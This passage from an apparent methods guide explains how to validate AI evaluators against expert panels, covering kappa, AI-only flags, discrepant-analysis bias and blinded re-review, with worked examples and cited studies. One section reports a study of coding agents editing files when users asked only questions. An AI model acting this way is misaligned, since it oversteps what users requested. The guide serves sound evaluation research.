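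Most of the gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Mukherjee and colleagues' results therefore suggest that AI evaluators differ from experts mainly because they share a different idea of quality, and less because they make the same factual mistakes. The clinical notes are an important exception. Models from two families did far worse on missing facts than on added ones, even though whether a note mentions a fact can be verified.

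AI reviewers of scientific papers also resemble one another. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 percent on average, compared with 3.1 percent for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less that is new than a second human does. Some of the shared criticisms are valid, and the AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, which may have led them to choose the most obvious ones.

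A panel of models still helps correct errors that its members make independently, and disagreement within it can show which items a person should examine. But Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot refer a failure it does not detect. If every model on the panel passes a note with a missing instruction, the models don't disagree and nobody looks at the note. Changing the task, as with the list of facts, or checking the record of actions with a program is more likely to catch such a fault than adding another model with the same prompt.

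Shared errors can also become more common once developers act on the scores. A team that keeps whichever version of a summariser the evaluator scores highest has no reason to reject one that leaves out medicines. Suppose that, in a new batch of 100 outputs from the hypothetical system, 15 that would have been sound now lack a medicine, and the evaluator detects none of the omissions. It would still pass 70 percent of the outputs, but the panel would pass 55 percent instead of 70. κ would drop from 0.71 to 0.44, and the team would find this out only by asking the experts to grade again.

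## What does it mean when the AI evaluator reports a problem the experts missed?

In the hypothetical study, the AI evaluator failed six outputs that the panel consensus passed, including two that all three experts passed. When researchers calculate κ, all six count as errors by the AI evaluator, even if it was right about some of them.

### Four kinds of AI-only flag

When only the AI evaluator flags a problem, the flag may be a false alarm, a real fault that the experts overlooked, or the result of a different reading of the rubric, as the earlier example of the missing blood thinner showed. The flag may also be accurate but trivial, as when the evaluator fails a summary for dating a clinic visit a day late.

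The panel is clearly wrong only when it overlooked a fault. If the disagreement is about whether a trivial error should fail the summary, or about how to read the rubric, the answer depends on what the people who wrote the rubric wanted to catch. Anyone who checks problems reported only by the AI therefore needs more options than "right" and "wrong".

When the AI evaluator correctly reports a problem the panel missed, κ falls unless the panel's label is corrected. Suppose two of the six outputs that only the AI evaluator failed contain real faults. If the evaluator had missed them too, its κ would have been 0.76 instead of 0.71. Correcting the two labels gives 26 shared fails, four AI-only flags, six panel-only flags and 64 shared passes. Observed agreement is then 90 percent and chance agreement 57.2 percent, so κ = 0.328/0.428 = 0.77. This correction is one-sided, because nobody has checked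 for faults in the 64 outputs that both the evaluator and the panel passed.

### Why experts overlook faults

Experts sometimes skip checks that take a lot of time. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of scientific papers. The AI reviewers could open the source code that came with a paper. For one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the code with the text and found that readers could not tell which version of the central formula the researchers had used. No other reviewer of that paper, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed and admitted not reading code regularly because it would take too long.

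There can also be a lot of material. Half of the 82 papers had 18 or more code files, and one had 8,285. The hospital cases that specialists reviewed for *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) averaged 103 images each, with a maximum of 1,272.

Specialists also notice different things. When two people reviewed the same paper in Kim and colleagues' study, the second made only 25.8 percent of the first's criticisms. Two other reviewers could therefore have made at most 52 percent of a person's criticisms, so at least 48 percent came from that person alone. Peer reviewers normally raise some points that nobody else does, so an AI criticism that no human made is not by itself a sign of unusual insight.

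### How many flags hold up?

OpenAI reported an early case in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model it trained to find errors in ChatGPT's answers, mainly in code. CriticGPT found errors in answers that people had rated flawless, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Later studies give a better idea of how often each happens.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated each criticism and named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages over papers.

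| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms, 0 to 2 | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. Part of this advantage probably comes from limiting each AI review to five criticisms, which left less room for minor ones. Human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 criticisms on average.

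About 26 percent of the AI criticisms (95 percent interval 15.9 to 34.5) raised a point that appeared in no human review. Of these, about 47 percent were correct and significant, 35 percent were correct but minor, and 18 percent were incorrect or unclear. At 4.2 criticisms per AI review, that is roughly 220 correct criticisms that no human had made, although some repeat others.

These figures depend on a language model, GPT-5.4, which decided whether two criticisms made the same point. It was right on 92.7 percent of 164 hand-labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues corrected the overall share for the model's error rates, but the correction cannot identify which criticisms were misclassified, so humans may also have made some of the criticisms counted as AI-only.

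The scientists' verdicts are also uncertain, especially their rejections. Two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8 percent of the time, with a κ of 0.28. If both rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that the second scientist agreed about 92 percent of the time when the first called a criticism correct, but only about 36 percent of the time when the first called it incorrect. A second scientist might therefore have judged some of the 18 false alarms in 100 to be correct.

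Existing datasets offer another test, because researchers can check whether their labels are wrong where AI models dispute them. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They combined the answers of four language models, each with four prompts, on 160 examples per dataset. Two experts then relabelled every disputed example without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and discussed the cases on which they differed. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

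| Dataset | Task | Labels the models disputed | Disputes the experts upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 of 160 | 27 (43%) |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 55 of 160 | 34 (62%) |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 28 of 160 | 13 (46%) |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 of 160 | 10 (28%) |
| All | | 182 of 640 | 84 (46%) |

Not all of the disputes resemble AI-only flags, because in some the models passed text that the original label had failed. For example, the dataset had marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source that calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee that year. The models labeled the sentence consistent, and the experts agreed.

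The models' confidence helped to separate good objections from bad ones. When the models gave their answer a probability above 95 percent, the experts upheld more than two thirds of the objections. A team with little time could therefore start with the objections in which the models were most confident.

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 percent. That gain is probably overstated, because the experts did not re-examine examples where the models agreed with the original label, so any errors the models shared with those labels remain. The two experts were also authors of the paper, and before their discussions they agreed on only 75.7 percent of examples (κ = 0.49).

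### A second panel for the hardest cases

In a study by Bassett and colleagues, pairs of specialists agreed on diagnoses for 300 inpatients of a public hospital in Johannesburg, and ten language models diagnosed the same patients from their records. To settle disputes, the two most senior panels then re-examined the 20 cases on which the models and the original panel disagreed most, with both sides' diagnoses available. Although the models were diagnosing patients rather than grading another system's output, the question of who was right is the same.

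Three language models scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 against those of the senior panels, considering accuracy, alternative diagnoses and patient safety. The original expert panels averaged 2.57 and the ten models averaged 2.93. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 3.29. Nine of the ten models scored above the expert panels in the published results, although a caption in the paper gives the number as seven. The estimated probability of a real lead was above 95 percent for only two models.

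The researchers picked these 20 cases because the models did very badly on them when judged against the original panels. When judged against the senior panels, the models' average was only 0.14 points lower than their average on all 300 cases. This suggests that much of their apparent failure on the 20 cases came from errors in the reference diagnoses.

The result is weak evidence about the other 280 cases, where disagreement was smaller and the original panels may well have been right. The senior panels' diagnosis is also an opinion, not an outcome such as an autopsy result, and seeing the models' proposals may have influenced it. GPT-5.1's score of 3.29 out of 5 suggests that the senior physicians often agreed fully with neither side.

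Examining the disputes also revealed that the models had mistakenly been given the written radiology reports as images too small to read. Bassett and colleagues reran every case with legible reports and published the new scores. If they had chosen the 20 cases before the rerun, the models may have contradicted some panels because the reports were illegible, even though the published scores are based on legible ones.

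### Disputes about the standard

Some problems that only the AI evaluator reports are factually accurate but still debatable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studied whether coding agents do more than users ask. One of its AI judges looked for agents that edit files when the user has only asked a question. To check this judge, one person labelled ten sessions without seeing its verdicts.

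The judge and the person agreed on seven of the ten sessions, for a κ of 0.44. In the other three, the judge reported a violation and the person did not. The agent had edited files in all three, but only comments or documentation, which the person considered immaterial. Under the rubric, any "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering" is a violation, so Lim and Neo conclude that the person misread it. Changing the person's labels for those three sessions would raise κ to 1.00.

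Lim and Neo settled the dispute themselves, and their conclusion follows from the wording of the rubric, but the annotator's reading is informative too. A reader who learns that one model, Kimi K3, edited files in 31 of 100 such sessions might want to know how many of the edits could have affected the program. When the sample is weighted to represent all 300 sessions, the annotator would have confirmed only 55 percent of the judge's flags. This is only a rough estimate, because it comes from ten sessions and one annotator.

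A similar dispute arose over a particle-physics paper in Kim and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 objected that the paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such details internally and nobody expects them in a publication. Unfamiliarity with such norms was the most common complaint about the AI reviewers, accounting for 54 of the 260 comments on their weaknesses.

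In these examples, one person or team decided what mattered, but several experts may not agree about that. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which flags from an AI auditor were meaningful. The urologists had the same guidelines and transcripts, but their agreement was slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the reference.

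A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose three urologists each accept half of the flags, and κ between any two of them is 0.20, on the border between slight and fair agreement. Each pair then agrees on 60 percent of the flags, and all three agree on 40 percent. If half of those unanimous decisions are acceptances, all three urologists accept 20 percent of the flags, a majority accepts 50 percent, and at least one accepts 80 percent. A study could report any of these three figures as the share of flags that are valid.

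The evaluator's own threshold is just as easy to change. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write notes of medical consultations. With one instruction, the AI judge confirmed 9.3 percent of the possible errors put to it. With another, and nothing else altered, it confirmed 79.0 percent. We can't learn much about the scribes from most of the additional flags if a different instruction would have removed them.

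### Counting false alarms

Other flags are wrong. In 37 comments, the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study pointed out that an AI reviewer had called something missing that was in the paper. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes its correction for that bias and gives the equation.

Researchers can measure how often AI reviewers detect errors, and how often they invent them, by planting errors in papers. Because they know where the planted errors are, they don't have to rely on experts to notice them. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general points such as contradictions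 between sections. Twelve AI reviewers read these copies and a clean copy of each paper.

| AI reviewer | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
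| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |

On the clean copies, most systems had fewer than 10 percent of their flags rejected as clearly false. Skepthical's rate was 2.8 percent in astrophysics (about three of 106 flags) and 4.0 percent in machine learning (about four of 99). Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Pooled across the stronger systems, mathematics flags were false 30 percent of the time in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent for flags about general issues.

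These percentages are lower than the 14 to 18 percent of AI criticisms that Kim and colleagues' scientists rejected, but the tasks and the counting methods differ. The "clean" copies are real preprints that can contain errors of their own, so someone has to decide whether each flag on them is true. Zubeldia and colleagues first discarded flags that were tentative or open to interpretation, then left most of these decisions to other language models, which may share the reviewers' mistakes. They did not count ambiguous flags as false.

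The comparison may also favor Skepthical, because its own mathematics module checked the mathematical flags. If that module makes a mistake when reviewing a paper, it could repeat the mistake when checking the flag. A person checked the adjudication for only one paper, and only for the detection of planted errors. The detection rates are therefore more trustworthy than the false-alarm rates, although errors planted by a language model may be easier or harder to find than those scientists make.

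King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared whole reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 paid human reviews of 124 draft papers. Both GPT-5.5 and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews, but a judge can prefer a review because it is thorough and clear without knowing whether each criticism is right. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims. This is evidence about correctness, but it does not show that the AI found serious faults the human reviewers had missed.

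### Why the share depends on prevalence

The share of AI-only flags that hold up is not a fixed property of the evaluator. It also depends on how many faults there are and how many of them the panel misses. Suppose the panel overlooks 20 percent of faulty outputs and passes every sound one. The AI evaluator catches half of the faults that the panel overlooked and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound outputs. For 2,000 outputs, this gives:

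| Faulty outputs | Missed by the panel | Of these, flagged by the AI | False alarms | Share of AI-only flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50%) | 200 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 600 (30%) | 120 | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| 100 (5%) | 20 | 10 | 95 | 10% |
| 20 (1%) | 4 | 2 | 99 | 2% |

As in the earlier table on rare faults, the evaluator is equally good in every row, but false alarms make up a larger share of its flags as faults become rarer.

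A more careful panel has the same effect. If the panel overlooked only 5 percent of the faults in the second row, the AI evaluator would find 15 of those 30 overlooked faults and still raise 70 false alarms. Only 18 percent of its AI-only flags would be right, instead of 46 percent. A high share can therefore mean that the evaluator is good at finding faults or that the panel was careless. The highest and lowest shares among the datasets that Nahum and colleagues checked fit this pattern. The experts upheld the largest share of disputes on BEGIN, where they found wrong labels on 21 percent of the examples, and the smallest share on PAWS, where they found them on 6 percent.

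If half of the problems that only the AI evaluator reports turn out to be real in a sample chosen to include extra suspected failures, a hospital whose summaries are mostly sound should expect a much smaller share of such reports to be real.

### What a few upheld flags prove

A single upheld flag proves that the panel consensus was wrong about one output. It is weak evidence that the AI evaluator has any skill at finding what experts miss, because an evaluator that flags enough outputs will sometimes be right by luck. Suppose four of the 70 outputs that the panel passed in the hypothetical study are actually faulty. An evaluator that picked six of the 70 at random would find at least one of the four 31 percent of the time, but would find two or more only 3 percent of the time.

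If experts upheld two of six flags, that would therefore be fairly good evidence that the evaluator has some skill. How much skill would still be very uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of flags upheld would run from 4 to 78 percent.

Finding two faults that none of the three experts reported would not show that the evaluator is better than the panel. Suppose the other four problems that only the evaluator flagged are false alarms, and the panel is right about all six that only it reported. The panel then found 30 of the 32 known faults, and the evaluator found 26.

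Together, the panel and the evaluator found all 32 faults. To find the two the panel missed, someone had to check six AI-only flags, or three per fault. At the 5 percent fault rate in the table, it would take more than ten checks per fault. That much checking may be worthwhile to catch a wrong dose, but probably not to catch a clinic visit dated a day late.

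## How can disagreements be re-examined without favouring either side?

Someone has to re-examine a disputed output to find out which side was right. Re-examining only the disputed outputs takes the least work, since the hypothetical study has 12 of them among 100 outputs. But if labels can change only where the two sides differ, corrections can only increase agreement.

If reviewers examine the 12 disputed outputs, uphold two of the AI-only flags and side with the panel on the other ten, κ rises from 0.71 to 0.77, as calculated earlier. Suppose they also read the 64 outputs that both sides passed and find that three contain faults nobody reported. Each column below gives the four cells of a two-by-two table, with the panel consensus as the reference in the first column and the corrected labels as the reference in the other two.

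| | First labels | Disputed labels corrected | Shared passes corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Only the AI evaluator fails | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the reference fails | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Both pass | 64 | 64 | 61 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 90% | 87% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 57.2% | 56% |
| κ | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Faults the AI evaluator caught | 24 of 30 (80%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 26 of 35 (74%) |

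κ ends up slightly below where it started. A team that stopped at the second column would report an improvement that exists only because nobody checked the agreements. Three overlooked faults in 64 passes is a realistic number, since AI evaluators and physicians both miss many omissions.

More careful reviewers would not remove this bias. Settling the 12 disputes by coin flip would decide about six in the AI evaluator's favour and raise κ to about 0.86, which is higher than the 0.77 that competent reviewers produced.

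### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s, when laboratories were adopting DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. A more sensitive new test detects infections that the old one missed, and a direct comparison counts these as false alarms. Laboratories therefore ran a further test on the disputed specimens and corrected the labels, a method known as discrepant analysis. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too high, even if the further test is perfect.

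The US Food and Drug Administration explains why with a constructed example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an older, imperfect test give different results for nine of 220 people. A perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine. The last column below shows what the perfect test would have revealed if everyone had taken it. The κ values are calculated from the published counts.

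| | New test against the older test | After correcting the nine disputes | New test against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| People with the condition whom the new test found | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |
| People without it whom the new test cleared | 171 of 176 (97.2%) | 174 of 174 (100%) | 168 of 169 (99.4%) |
| κ | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

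Both tests missed the same six people with the condition and wrongly flagged the same person without it. Discrepant analysis counts all seven results as correct because the tests agreed on them. The new test therefore appears to miss one of 46 people with the condition, when it actually misses seven of 51.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998) defended the method in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, arguing that specificity after discrepant analysis is typically less biased than specificity measured against culture, the older method. The FDA's example fits that claim, because the corrected specificity of 100 percent is closer to the true 99.4 percent than the uncorrected 97.2 percent is. But the correction makes the sensitivity estimate much worse, which matters more for an AI evaluator whose main job is to catch faults.

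Hadgu replied in a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, that the overestimates can be large enough to matter clinically. Hadgu also objected to the method in principle, because a new test should have no part in deciding who has the disease, yet in discrepant analysis its results determine which specimens are retested. An AI evaluator has the same influence when its disagreements with the panel determine which outputs the reviewers see.

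The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disputed cases. It requires researchers to resolve disputes with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing the truth, and to apply that standard to at least some of the agreed cases too. Resolving the disputes alone can show which side is right more often, but not by how much.

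Some studies still use this practice. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results, could not resolve 34 of them, and still reported that positive agreement had "improved" to 95.3 percent. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is a better model. It also investigated its discrepancies, but reported the findings separately and did not change the performance figures.

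Studies of AI evaluators can easily make the same mistake, as Nahum and colleagues did by having experts relabel only the disputed examples.

A second panel of experts is not automatically a reference standard. For a question of fact, such as whether a summary lists every current medicine, a reviewer who checks the whole record line by line comes close to one. Where experts can reasonably disagree, no such standard exists, and a second panel only adds more opinions.

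### How many agreements to review

Reviewers can read a random sample of the outputs on which the two sides agreed, rather than all of them, and scale up what they find. If they read 20 of the 64 shared passes, each one represents 3.2 outputs. If three of the 64 were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain about one of them on average. Finding one would give an estimate of 3.2 faulty outputs and a κ of 0.70, the same κ they would get from reading all 64.

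But a sample of 20 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If one of the 20 outputs is faulty, the whole group could contain anywhere from one to 13 faulty outputs (95 percent interval), which puts κ anywhere between 0.75 and 0.52. There is also a 32 percent chance that the sample contains none of the three. With only 100 outputs, reviewing them all makes more sense. Sampling becomes worthwhile with thousands of outputs, when a few hundred randomly chosen agreements give a fairly precise estimate with far less reviewing.

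The reviewers should also sample outputs that both sides failed. Both sides may have rejected a sound output, for instance because they read a rubric too strictly.

Some researchers try to reduce the review work further with a statistical model. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compares an updated diagnostic model with its predecessor after reviewing only 307 of 4,302 episodes. The estimated specificity was 87.5 percent (95 percent interval 83.9 to 92.0), close to the 88.9 percent from a separate validation. The interval was wider than in the validation because many of the statistical model's inputs were uncertain. A new AI evaluator often has no earlier study to supply such inputs.

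Once the labels are corrected, fairness requires scoring the panel against them as well as the AI evaluator. If the reviewers correct only the disputed labels in the hypothetical study, the panel's κ with the corrected labels is 0.95 and the AI evaluator's is 0.77. If they also correct the three errors that the panel and the AI evaluator share, the values fall to 0.89 and 0.70. Leaving the agreements unchecked therefore inflates both scores.

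### Reviewers who see the AI's verdict

Even if the right outputs are chosen, reviewers can be biased when they see what the AI evaluator decided. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

Reviewers may also revise a verdict differently if they know it came from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to revise a deliberately wrong score on identical student work. The score was randomly set too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled as coming from a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating if they believed an AI had given it than if they believed a person had. The label made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient.

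Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to the experts' belief that the AI was more able and more responsible for the score. The 22 percent is relative, so if experts who corrected a person's score ended up 10 points from the objective rating, those who corrected the AI's would have ended up about 12 points from it.

An unfounded AI-only flag resembles the harsh score with the AI label, because the AI evaluator has failed a sound output and a reviewer must decide whether to overrule it. If the result carries over from marks to pass/fail labels, reviewers who know where a flag came from will uphold too many false alarms. If reviewers in the hypothetical study uphold two of the four false alarms along with the two real faults, κ rises to 0.82 instead of 0.77. This overstatement adds to the bias from ignoring the agreements.

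*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) examines how experts react to wrong AI scores after forming their own judgements. EduPanel is an AI evaluator that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the AI's score and its reasons, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points off. After they screened out unsuitable cases, 26 of these planted errors remained. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered any of its scores.

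The raters caught 44 percent of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the wrong score as 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave equally low ratings to 10 percent of the AI's sound scores. Larger errors were easier to notice, and the raters caught 29 percent of the scores that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

However, the experts rarely revised their own scores. On the planted errors, they revised 21 percent of 312 ratings, and 17 percent of those revisions moved towards the wrong score. That is about 11 ratings, or under 4 percent of the total. On the AI's sound scores, 16 percent of all ratings moved in the right direction. The paper compares the 17 and 16 percent, but the first is a share of revised ratings and the second a share of all ratings. When both are measured as shares of all ratings, experts followed good advice more than four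 times as often as bad advice.

This is more reassuring than the mammography result, but the set-up made bad advice easier to resist. The experts had already committed to a score, and the researchers had excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar output and the AI's verdict at the same time has neither advantage.

The same study suggests that the person who sets the reference labels can also be swayed. One researcher set them after reading the experts' scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. The table shows the average distance, in points, between the AI's scores and two sets of reference labels. One version of EduPanel uses a Gemini model, which supplied the comments in the study, and the other uses a GPT model.

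| Reference labels | Gemini version | GPT version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' first scores, without the highest and lowest | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Labels set by the researcher who had read the AI's comments | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Both versions were equally close to the experts' scores, but the researcher's labels were much closer to those of the Gemini version, whose comments the researcher had apparently read. Those comments may have correctly pointed the researcher to real problems, or they may have biased the researcher towards Gemini's scores. The two explanations are hard to separate, although the researcher's labels differed from the AI's on 47 percent of the scores. Dong and colleagues sensibly use the experts' first scores as the main comparison.

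### What blinding costs

One drawback of hiding the AI's verdict is that a reviewer may miss the same fault the panel missed. In one of the EduPanel videos, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. None of the 12 experts objected in the first round, and one admitted they lacked the knowledge to judge. The AI evaluator correctly reported the error. Another 12 people with the same background might well have missed it too.

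A two-stage review can avoid most of this problem. Reviewers first label each output without any hints. They then receive a list of specific claims to check, such as "The summary omits a blood thinner that the patient is taking", with no indication of who made them. The list should include both the panel's claims and the AI evaluator's, worded and formatted in the same way. It should also include some deliberately false claims, so that the team can measure how often reviewers accept them. Keeping the labels from both stages lets the team see how much the claims changed the reviewers' minds.

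If reviewers know that they are seeing only disputed outputs, they can infer the AI evaluator's verdict even when its name is removed. With two possible labels, if the panel passed an output, the AI must have failed it. Even without the panel's label, reviewers know that one side failed every output in the batch. Mixing in outputs on which both sides agreed removes that clue and also supplies the random sample needed to correct the bias.

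### 121 disputed proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, shows that re-examining disagreements can reveal a lot even if nobody changes a label. Three inexpensive language models graded 1,000 proofs of Olympiad problems that human experts had already graded from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. The strictest rule passed a proof only if all three models passed it. This rule disagreed with the human grade on 121 proofs. It passed 45 that the human had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed.

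A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then graded 40 of the disputed proofs again without seeing any earlier grade.

| Dispute | Proofs re-graded | GPT-5.5 sided with the models | GPT-5.5 sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models pass, human fails | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Models fail, human passes | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Both | 40 | 18 | 22 |

Coin flips would have favored each side about 20 times, so the result does not favor either. Grayzel therefore concludes only that the disagreements are not mostly clear mistakes by the models. GPT-5.5's decisions often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

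The study also shows how much bias correcting only the disputed labels could have introduced. GPT-5.5's verdicts, scaled to the sizes of the two groups, would have favoured the models on about 59 of the 121 disputed proofs. Changing those labels would have raised κ from 0.72 to about 0.86, the same increase expected from settling each dispute with a coin flip. Grayzel kept the original labels and reported the second grading separately. Nobody re-graded the 879 proofs on which the two sides agreed, so the number of shared errors remains unknown.

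Reading the disputed grades also showed that the human graders and the models used different scales. The human graders could give any grade from 0 to 7, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The nearest grade available to the models was 6, which counts as a pass. The difference in scales could therefore account for up to 71 percent of these apparent false passes.

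GPT-5.5 could not settle these cases properly because it had to use the same four grades. When it sided with the human on proofs that the models had passed, it gave a 0 or a 1, which differed from the human's grade by 2.9 points on average. Giving the models the full scale would address the cause more directly than re-grading the proofs.

### A procedure for re-examining labels

1. Keep the first labels from the AI evaluator and from every expert, and record any corrections separately. Abou Mrad and colleagues also ask researchers to retain the original ratings. Without them, nobody can recalculate κ or see how much the review changed.

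2. Mix all the disputed outputs with random samples of the shared passes and shared fails, and put them in random order. In the hypothetical study, the reviewers could read the 12 disputed outputs, 20 of the 64 shared passes and 10 of the 24 shared fails, or 42 in all. If there are too many disputed outputs to review, a random sample of those will do as well.

3. Hide both sides' labels, and don't tell the reviewers which outputs are disputed. The reviewers should not have served on the original panel, because they might recognise an output and defend their earlier vote. They should label each output before they see any claims about it.

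4. Before the reviewers open the first output, write down the rule for settling disputes. It should state how many reviewers must agree to change a label, whether a trivial error counts as a fault, and what happens when both labels are defensible. In Lim and Neo's small study of coding agents, the choice of rule could have made the difference between moderate and perfect agreement. A team that chooses its rule after seeing the votes can, without meaning to, choose the one that gives the higher κ.

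5. Report κ before and after the review, with the full table of counts for each. In the second calculation, weight each sampled output by the number it represents, and give a confidence interval that allows for the sampling. Also report how many labels changed among the disputed outputs, the shared passes and the shared fails, and give the panel's own κ with the corrected labels.

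## When is agreement high enough for the AI evaluator to stand in for the panel?

In the hypothetical study, the AI evaluator's κ with the expert panel is 0.71. That may be enough to decide which of two systems is better, but probably not to screen patient summaries one at a time. Each use is vulnerable to different errors, and κ combines them all into a single number.

| Use | Errors that do the most damage | What to measure |
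|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Errors that are more common on one system than on another | Sensitivity and specificity for each system |
| Estimating a failure rate | Errors that become more or less common on new outputs | Expert labels on a random sample of the new outputs |
| Screening single outputs | Missed faults | Sensitivity, and the share of passed outputs that are faulty |
| Choosing or training a system | Faults that the evaluator never detects | A fresh comparison of the old and new systems by experts |

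A fixed κ threshold would also accept an evaluator on some material and reject it on other material, because κ drops as faults become rarer. Passing the alternative annotator test is not enough to justify replacing the panel either, because the test treats all kinds of error alike.

### Ranking two systems

If a share θ of a system's outputs is faulty, the evaluator flags this share of them:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

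When an evaluator has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems, the difference between their flag rates is the true difference in failure rates multiplied by Youden's index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the example, J is 0.80 + 0.914 − 1 = 0.714. If system A fails on 10 percent of outputs and system B on 14 percent, the evaluator will flag 15.7 percent of A's outputs and 18.6 percent of B's, which shrinks the gap from 4 points to 2.9 but keeps the order right. Even a mediocre evaluator can therefore rank such systems correctly if it grades enough outputs.

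But if most of B's faults are missing medicines and the evaluator catches only half of B's faults, it will flag 14.4 percent of B's outputs and wrongly rank B ahead of A.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, show how to look for this problem. They model each score as the result of several influences:

score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system + β₃ × (grader × system)

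The left-hand side is an underlying quality score, which the model divides into the grades given. β₁ measures whether the AI evaluator is generally stricter or more lenient than a person. This affects a failure rate but not the ranking, because it applies equally to both systems. β₃ measures whether the evaluator favors one system more than a person does, which can change the ranking. Researchers can add other influences, such as response length, and the method gives a range of plausible values for the effect of each. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their examples show how to detect a bias but not how common it is.

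### Correcting a failure rate

If sensitivity and specificity are known, researchers can solve the first formula for θ. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the evaluator flags 20 percent of a new system's outputs. The estimated failure rate is (0.20 + 0.914 − 1)/0.714 = 16 percent. In 1,000 outputs, that means 160 are faulty. The evaluator flags 128 of them and wrongly flags 72 of the 840 sound outputs.

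Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to AI evaluators and add a confidence interval. The standard error is approximately

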